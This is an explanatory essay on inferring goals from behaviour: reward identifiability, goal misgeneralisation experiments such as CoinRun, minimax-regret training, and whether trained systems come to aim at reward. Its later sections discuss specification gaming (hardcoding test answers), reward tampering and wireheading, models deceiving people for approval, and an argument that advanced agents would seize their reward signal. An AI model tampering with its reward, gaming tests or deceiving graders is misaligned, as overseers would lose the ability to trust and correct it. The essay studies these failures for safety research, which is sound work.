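In our café example, people who compare complete walks from home cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards, because the new rewards lower the total for both walks by 2. People who compare only the first steps can, because entering the park and entering the market are both worth 0 under the original rewards but −2 and 2.5 under the new ones.

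The noise in these comparisons is useful because how often people disagree indicates how much better one example is than another. If people always chose the better example, their choices would show only how the examples rank.

The entry about situations the agent can't reach applies to the corridor. If the coin always lies on square 7, no recording includes a coin on square 1, so a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end both fit the recordings. An observer of the trained program therefore can't tell whether it pursues the coin or the right-hand end, and neither can a designer who knows only the reward.

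### When the ambiguity matters

Someone building a program to do the same task in the same environment may not need the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these kinds of data are enough for this, because all the rewards that fit them have the same optimal policies. Comparisons without noise are an exception, because if we know only that A is better than B and B is better than C, we can't tell whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

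Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose a bus is equally likely to go to the beach or the library. A passenger might get a reward of 1 at either place, or 2 at the beach and 0 at the library. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so the passenger will take the bus equally often. If the timetable changes and nine buses out of ten go to the library, the average stays at 1 in the first case but falls to 0.2 in the second. If walking gives a reward of 0.5, the passenger should still take the bus in the first case but walk in the second.

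Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Suppose an action's results have different probabilities in the old and new environments. Then, for any average value we choose, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, we can't shift reward from one result to another, and this particular problem disappears.

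All these results also assume that the observer is right about the process that generated the data. People are rarely perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of wrong assumptions about that process to later work.

### Agents that may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we can infer about an agent's preferences from its behaviour if we don't know how rational it is. The paper divides the agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

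Any reward then fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. Here are three explanations of an agent that always goes right:

| Explanation | Reward for right | Reward for left | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| It is exactly wrong | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| It has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Goes right whatever the rewards are |

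Watching the agent in more corridors will not determine its goal. The action with the highest reward under R always has the lowest reward under −R, so an agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R will do the same thing everywhere. If the agent turns left when the coin is on the left, that rules out the habit "go right", but not a longer list of responses with an entry for every position of the coin.

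How much this ambiguity matters depends on what we mean by a goal. If a goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, then maximising R and minimising −R are two descriptions of the same goal. The ambiguity is more serious when we want to know what would be good for someone whose behaviour often fails to achieve what they want. For example, someone who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop but repeatedly fail.

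Suppose a machine has to decide whether to give this person cigarettes, and the right decision is worth 1 to them and the wrong one −1 (our numbers). The wrong decision leaves the person worse off by 2 than the right one would. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if the reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

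### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour would exclude seemingly absurd ones, such as that the person consistently minimises a reward. They used a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour has a million characters. Any planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour become such a program once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so together they can't be much shorter than a million characters.

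The strange explanations are barely longer than this minimum. For the fixed habit, we take the million-character program and add an instruction to ignore the reward. For the rational agent, we define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and add an instruction to take the highest reward. For the agent that always chooses the worst action, we negate that reward and change the instruction to take the lowest.

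The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which behaviour is a mistake. In anchoring experiments, people's offers for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security numbers. Suppose someone offers £12 for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number and £8 after seeing a low one. The bottle might be worth £8, £10 or £12 to them. A program can reproduce the offers without specifying which value is right, but a description of the person's preferences and biases must specify it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

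"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" does not prove that the acceptable explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the others. But even if it is among the shortest, the others are almost as short, so simplicity gives us little reason to choose it. Simplicity also can't distinguish the person's true reward from its exact opposite, since we can turn one explanation into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the rule that turns reward into behaviour.

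The argument depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true planner and reward, but we would already have to know both to do so.

### Watching agents in different conditions

If we are willing to assume that agents are rational, or make mistakes in a known way, we can recover much more by watching them in different conditions. The two sets of rewards in the café example are a simple case. We constructed the new set so that the changes would cancel at a discount rate of 0.9. An agent with a rate of 0.5 would value the routes differently:

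| Route | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Park, café | 0.5 | −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5 |
| Market, square, café | 0.25 | 2.5 − 0.5 × 4.1 = 0.45 |

The impatient agent also goes through the park with the original rewards, but it goes through the market with the new ones. We can therefore tell the two sets of rewards apart by watching a patient agent and an impatient one that have the same rewards.

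*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a general result of this kind for two agents that have the same reward but different discount rates, or different probabilities for the results of their actions. Both agents must vary their choices in a known way, much like a Boltzmann-rational agent. Some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same because they can be offset by adding potentials, so the two environments must differ enough that only a constant change can be hidden this way in both. If a single reward then explains both agents, we know it up to a constant.

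A different discount rate is not always enough to identify the reward. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if the agents' actions have the same results, the environment must also meet a further condition. The paper also includes a negative result for parts of the environment that no action affects, such as the weather. If nothing a person does changes how much sunshine they get, their choices will not reveal whether they enjoy it. We would have to watch them choose between a sunny city and a rainy one.

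We also need to know the agents' discount rates. In a small test environment, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried pairs of assumed rates for two expert agents, in steps of 0.01. For every pair, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, so we could not tell from their behaviour which rates were right. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. When the paper used its full set of experts, only the true rates fitted.

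Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh considered the most favourable case, in which we see an agent act optimally under every possible set of results for its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that we then know the reward except for its scale and an added constant. No one can watch a person in every possible environment, but developers can come closer with a program because, unlike Adams's rats, it can be copied and each copy tested in a different corridor. Each test can rule out goals that a different action would have served better, but any goal that fits the program's behaviour in all the tests will remain.

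### Assuming something about rationality

None of these methods can rule out the agent that minimises −R, because it behaves like the agent that maximises R in every environment and at every discount rate. To rule it out, we have to assume something about how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that we can't derive them from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't work out what ought to be from what is.

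Even a reasonable assumption can lead us to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the smoker lights up on nine occasions out of ten. If we assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, we infer that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to the smoker than not smoking. But suppose cravings add 3 to the log-odds of smoking without making it any better for the smoker. Then the difference in value is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, and the smoker would rather not smoke. From the smoker's choices, we can infer only that the preference and the craving add up to 2.2.

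Some researchers have used programs to infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This can correct for the biases they included, but the program may still mistake a bias they left out for a preference. Others start with a roughly rational planner and let the program adjust it to fit the behaviour. This requires less knowledge of particular biases, but still assumes that people are not very far from rational.

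People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. We could also ask the smoker, but we would have to assume that people know and report what they want, and their answers to questions about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Evidence from inside a brain or a network might help, since the planner and the reward could leave separate traces there even when behaviour does not distinguish them.

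## What trained agents pursue in new situations

The example of the coin at the end of the corridor simplifies a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

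The agent trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts for 200 million steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, because the coin may lie in its path, so we can't judge the failure by counting coins alone. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

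Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often the agent would hit it by accident. The agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that the average reward was nearly the same whether or not the agent could see the coin.

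When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on position until the region was quite large.

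### The wall, the keys and the critic

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be going right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, as we would expect if it was going right.

The agent used an actor–critic method, in which the actor chooses moves and the critic estimates the value of each situation. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell after it passed through. The actor therefore moved the agent away from the situation with the highest estimate. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

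In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though this delayed its reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

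The researchers suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. Someone who watched only the training would have seen an agent that was very good at opening chests.

### Competence without an inner goal

An agent that fails in a new situation may be pursuing a goal other than the intended one, or it may have stopped doing anything sensible. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it responds to its surroundings by a fixed rule. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if the first explanation is better but the agent earns little of the intended reward.

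They tested this on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. These results depend on restricting the fixed rule to respond only to the type of square in front of it, because a long enough list of responses can reproduce any behaviour, as we saw with the agent that always goes right.

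Shah and colleagues use a broader definition. The behaviour must fit some unintended goal, and the system must be capable of the intended one, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do the task well. They say that the system need not have an internal representation of a goal or a desire to achieve it. Skinner could have accepted this definition, since we can apply it by watching what the system does.

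In one striking example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent earned rewards only for its own visits. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It received its past reward as an input, so it could have noticed the mistake if it had been aiming at reward itself.

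When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It failed in this new situation too, but this time it did not act competently, and its score fell much less.

An agent's own success can put it in a new situation. In a small grid world, Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters. The agents could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but gave no reward. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of turning to apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had already met situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

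The same kind of failure can occur without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When they told Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rules "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agent that followed the wrong bot is an exception, since another group had built it for a different purpose.

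*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is wrong, improving the model only helps the agent reach the wrong outcome more efficiently.

### Preferences after one or two goals

The CoinRun experiments compare one intended goal with one or two unintended ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences among many objects from the sequence of goals in its training.

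The researchers trained their agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which the agents received as images. Each maze contained an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for any move that did not reach it. The researchers first trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which brought the total to 108 agents. For the later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

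Each test put an agent in a maze with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The 24 objects, including some with a colour and shapes that had never been goals, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts with every pair.

Training had never required the agents to choose between most of these objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The difference between two scores determines how often the agent should reach one object before the other, as in Boltzmann rationality. If an agent reaches A before B 73 per cent of the time, and B before C 73 per cent of the time, it should reach A before C about 88 per cent of the time.

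The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near ties, 89.73 per cent of these predictions were correct. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences about objects that had never brought them any reward.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The maze walls were also black, so agents trained on black objects relied mainly on shape.

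Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature.

When two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object was then trained on a red cross. It came to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

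### A model with a few changing values

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model with ten latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. These variables determine how much an agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and an agent is more likely to pursue an object with a higher value.

The model simulates training by changing these variables in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. If v is the value of the goal object, each change is proportional to

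1 − τv

The constant τ (tau) represents how far the agents fall short of perfect performance. The changes stop when v reaches 1/τ, which we call the target.

For example, suppose all features are equally salient, so agents learn about each at the same rate, and training on one feature does not affect the others. In our illustration, all values start at 0 and the target is 4. We first train the agent on a red cross. Its value has to rise by 4, which red and cross share equally, so each gets 2.

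Next we train the same agent on a red ring. Red is already worth 2 and ring is worth 0, so the object starts at 2, which is 2 short of the target. Red and ring each gain 1. The value of cross does not change, because the agent sees no crosses at this stage.

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
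| Red cross, then blue ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After training on the red cross and then the red ring, the agent should prefer the shape it was trained on first. A blue cross has a value of 2 and a blue ring a value of 1, so when both are present, the agent should reach the cross first in about 73 per cent of the attempts in which it reaches either. It should even prefer a red cross, with a value of 5, to the red ring it has just been trained on, with a value of 4.

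This resembles blocking, in which an animal learns little about a tone when a light already predicts the food. Here red already supplies half of the target, so the ring gains less. A blue ring has no features in common with the first stage, so both of its features reach 2. In this simple case, Rescorla and Wagner's rule gives the same numbers if 4 is the greatest strength that the outcome can support and all the signals have equal learning rates. Blocking is partial here because red shared the first stage with the cross. If red had reached 4 by itself, the ring would have gained nothing.

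The full model does not assume that all features are equally salient. When Brown and Young fitted it to their agents, the learning strength was about 8.9 for cross and about 4.5 for red. If we use these figures but keep our other assumptions, training on a red cross raises the value of cross to about 2.7 and that of red to only 1.3. The full model also allows for confusion between features. In the fitted version, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, which had never been goals, and training on crosses lowered the value of rings. The fitted target was about 1.4, and the latent variables started at a slightly negative value.

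### Does the model need the order of training?

The model uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler models by measuring how far the predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, with 0 meaning a perfect prediction. They tested the models on training sequences left out of the fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the models only to agents with one goal and predicted the choices of agents with two.

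| Model | Error on new training sequences | Error on two goals after fitting to one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Guesses all outcomes equally | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model that uses only the last goal predicted poorly, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker. If our simple agent had learned to pursue the red cross and the red ring at the same time, red would be worth about 2.7 and each shape about 1.3, so the agent would have no preference between the shapes. A model that treats the goals as learned together predicted the real agents' choices almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not describe the effect of order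 correctly.

The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent when the researchers excluded attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures may be slightly too high because the researchers tested the model on the same data they used to fit it.

### History and hidden variables

Skinner could claim this as a success for his approach. If we know which objects an agent trained on, and in what order, we can predict many of its later choices without examining the network. That history also determines the values in the model, so they are the kind of middle link he thought we could leave out.

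His critics could reply that the prediction depends on the middle link. With 298 agents and 276 pairs, relating every training sequence directly to every choice would take more than 82,000 separate relations. The latent variables replace these with a single way of learning and choosing, which also lets us predict the effects of training sequences that nobody has tried. Miller had made the same argument about thirst.

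But we can't conclude that the agents contain these variables. Brown and Young fitted the model to the agents' behaviour and did not look for its variables among the network's 4.8 million parameters. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the value of red is an intervening variable, which summarises how training affects choices. The network might make the same choices without any part that corresponds to this value.

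The model also needs information about the learner that is not in the training history. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young usually found the opposite. The two studies used different networks and images. An observer who knew only that each agent had earned rewards for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape could not have predicted which feature it would follow.

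Brown and Young's study covers only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two goals in sequence. They trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point, so we can't tell how much a particular agent's preferences are due to chance. They argue that the large number of similar training sequences partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but not for individual agents. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its parts also suits coloured shapes better than most goals, because how much someone likes a thing, such as a knife, can depend on the situation.

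### Training where the agent does worst

If a designer knows that an agent might confuse the coin with the right-hand end, a few levels with the coin elsewhere may be enough to prevent the confusion. A confusion that nobody has thought of is harder to prevent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for levels where the agent does much worse than it could.

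Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, if it never meets the cheese by accident in the other level. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so we might accept any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average, including this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, for returns between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be accepted if the levels that distinguish the two goals are no more common than the shortfall we accept.

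They therefore measure regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in the 99 ordinary levels and 1 in the remaining level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible. Here the adversary would keep choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

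Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well. If the cheese is walled off, every policy gets 0, and the agent can learn nothing from the level. The best possible return is also 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary would not favour that level.

The guarantee is strong in theory. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so its regret is always zero. An agent within 0.01 of this ideal has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any later mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen, so it cannot do badly there by pursuing another goal.

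The researchers trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. Two were mazes with cheese, which was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in the other. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner maze and the key game until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the goals. In the maze with the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that had worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

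The adversary in these experiments was a program that kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also produced slightly altered copies of these levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of the levels distinguished the goals. The advanced version was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, provided that it was given the best possible return in each level.

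Outside such simple worlds, we usually don't know the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. In the key game, agents seldom did well by chance in the levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary underestimated the regret. The advanced version then did worse than ordinary training. When no training level distinguished the goals, the regret-based methods also failed unless the adversary could change levels to create ones that did.

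The main attraction of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method is that the designer does not need to know the wrong goal in advance. However, they assume that the agent can practise in the levels that would reveal this goal. A simulator may be able to move a piece of cheese anywhere, but developers cannot simulate everything a system will meet in use. They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. The designer is least likely to have checked the reward in rare and unusual situations, and if it is wrong there, the adversary will train the agent to pursue the mistake.

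## Do trained systems come to aim at reward itself?

The agent in CoinRun missed the only reward in the game when it ran past the coin. Some AI safety researchers have expected a different failure, in which a capable system works out where its reward comes from, aims at reward for its own sake and takes control of the source. They call this wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent a small electric current to certain parts of their brains.

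### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will generally not produce systems that aim at reward itself. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, if it can either get reward without doing the task or do the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. An agent could meet this definition by habit, without representing reward internally.

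One of Turner's examples is an agent, which we can picture as a robot, that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press updates its network. Turner mainly discusses policy-gradient methods, in which reward only scales the change to the policy. Each press therefore strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this knowledge gives it no reason to do so, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button.

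Turner thinks the robot would even have a reason to leave the button alone. If it wants rubbish put away, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about button presses instead, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. He suggests that people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

The robot might still press the button by accident during training. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 attempts on average (our numbers). In 1,000 attempts, the chance that it never presses the button is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In 100,000 attempts, that chance is about 0.005 per cent, so the robot will almost certainly press the button, and the resulting update will make another press more likely. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

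Some algorithms are guaranteed to find a policy that maximises reward. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, eventually raises the value of every state that leads to a large reward. Turner points out that if people learned like this, they would cross the world for a drug they had never tried. Real learners can't try everything, partly because some actions would destroy them, so he thinks we can infer little about such learners from these guarantees.

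Turner rejects the common objection that, because training selects agents that get high reward, it should produce agents that aim at reward. He argues that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly aim to spread their genes. He also argues that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as the colour of the object the agent has to reach.

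This reply shows that reward need not become the goal, but not that it is unlikely to, because reward is still one of the candidate goals that fit the training. The comparison with evolution is also less one-sided than it seems, since many people strongly want their children and grandchildren to do well. Turner accepts that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to have some weaker desires for reward.

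### Reward as selection

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates Turner's argument with an analogy. In reinforcement learning, the training process usually scores a program's attempts afterwards and adjusts the program, which need not receive the score. Ringer thinks this is more like selective breeding than like the common example of a dog that learns to sit because it wants a biscuit. If you ask 100 dogs to sit and breed only from those that do, eventually the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit.

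Skinner also explained behaviour by selection, but the animals he described ate the food they were given as a reward. Ringer argues that the learner doesn't have even that contact with its reward.

It also changes how we should describe the common worry that a model will deceive people to get more reward. Ringer separates two ways this could happen. People might approve of deceptive answers by mistake, and training would then make such answers more common, whether or not the model had any goal. Or training might produce a model with an internal goal closely related to people's approval, and the model might deceive people to achieve it.

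Ringer adds that such a goal would obviously not be "get more reward", because the model never receives its reward as an input. This claim is too strong, because designers can include an agent's past reward in its input, as they did with the agent that followed the wrong bot to the coloured spheres. A language model can also learn about reward from text about it, even if no reward appears in its input.

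### Agents that plan for reward

The case that trained systems aim at reward itself is strongest for agents that choose their actions by predicting reward. Suppose the robot has a model of the world and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. If the model correctly predicts that holding down the button brings more reward than tidying, the robot will hold down the button, even if it has never done so.

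Designers can prevent some planners from aiming at reward itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses reward tampering, in which an agent changes the mechanism that computes or records its reward. One solution is for the agent to judge every predicted future by its present reward function. If that function rewards a clean floor, a future in which the floor is dirty and the agent holds down its reward button scores zero, however large the resulting reward signal. A planner therefore has an incentive to tamper only if it aims to maximise the signal it will receive rather than to achieve the outcome its present reward function describes.

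Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal. We might give it a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies us, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute this.

We can put numbers on the robot's choice. Let p be the probability, in the robot's estimate, that the signal itself is what matters. Tidying is worth 1 either way, because it produces both a clean floor and a signal. Tampering is worth 10 if the signal is what matters and 0 if it isn't. The expected values are:

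Tidying: 1

Tampering: 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

The robot should tamper if p is above 0.1. Training can't push p towards zero, because the signal has accompanied every success. The robot might test the two hypotheses by triggering the signal while the floor is dirty. It would still receive the usual number, and if it treats that number as a measure of success, it will conclude that the floor never mattered.

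Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a sufficiently advanced agent to intervene in how it gets its reward. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. But their argument assumes an agent that plans rationally towards a goal it is still uncertain about, and that does not start out strongly convinced that the reward signal is only a message. It does not establish that training a network by policy gradients will produce such an agent. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would wirehead, but he doubts that real trained systems come to resemble it as they improve.

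Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned like a human brain might behave, takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's. In his account, a person considers possible plans, and the brain's estimates of reward, learned from experience, determine which plan appeals most. Someone can therefore know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still not want it, because the idea of taking it has not acquired a high value. If the person does take it, the estimate may rise sharply, and they may want it very much. Byrnes thinks agents like this could come to aim at reward but would not inevitably do so.

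The arguments apply to different kinds of learner:

| Learner | What reward does | Does the learner aim at reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient from a random start | Scales changes to the policy | Only if training happens to strengthen this |
| Value learner that tries everything | Sets the values that determine choices | It learns to get as much as it can, including by tampering |
| Planner that maximises the predicted signal | Serves as the target of the search | Yes, by design |
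| Brain-like planner with learned estimates | Gives value to ideas through experience | Possibly, especially after it has tried tampering |
| Language model trained by policy gradient | Scales changes to a network that already has the concept of reward | Possibly |

### One goal for every task

Developers train language models on many kinds of tasks, which gives reward an advantage over other possible goals. A desire to tidy rubbish doesn't help a model write a poem, but a desire to please the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) helps with both tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so longer training should make models more likely to rely on it. Turner had allowed for this in 2022, writing that training on a broad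 range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, but thoughts about each task only in its own setting.

This goal is also hard to train away. Moving the coin during training helped in CoinRun, but no such change works against an agent that aims at reward and predicts the grader correctly, because the agent will pursue the reward wherever the designers move it. If the grader makes predictable mistakes, this agent will earn more reward than one that does the task as intended.

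In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris used what they call the behavioral selection model to examine which motivations would gain influence during training because of the behaviour they produce. Seeking reward is one such motivation, but a system with some other long-term aim might do just as well in training if it sought reward to protect that aim. So might a system with a mix of narrower drives that together happened to fit its training.

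Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to favour the first of these over the second. Both involve a single goal that applies everywhere, but a system with a hidden aim also has to work out repeatedly that seeking reward will serve that aim. If the extra reasoning is never needed in training, it may gradually disappear. This is plausible, but it assumes that training tends to produce simple motivations, and we don't know how a network's complexity relates to our descriptions of its goals. Training may produce a jumble of drives more easily than a single goal, because it can build each drive separately.

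### Gaming a task and tampering with reward

Language models often earn reward without doing what developers intended. For example, a model asked to write a function may hardcode the answers to the tests. This is specification gaming, though people usually call it "reward hacking" and sometimes take it as proof that models want reward.

Turner has since objected that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had applied it both to programs that exploit bugs in video games and to agents that might tamper with the sensor that counts their score. A model that hardcodes answers has found a bad solution to its task, but it may not be aiming at the reward that training assigns. In Turner's view, almost everything that researchers have observed in language models is specification gaming of this kind, whereas his 2022 argument was about whether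 systems come to aim at reward itself.

Turner no longer accepts one of his earlier arguments, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training and would develop other goals first. Language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. They may already reason about reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one without deliberate encouragement.

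He has published a test for this prediction. It would fail if a published study found a system trained by reinforcement learning that met three conditions:

- It chooses a higher reward signal without completing the task, over completing the task without the higher signal, more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks.
- This behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
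- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

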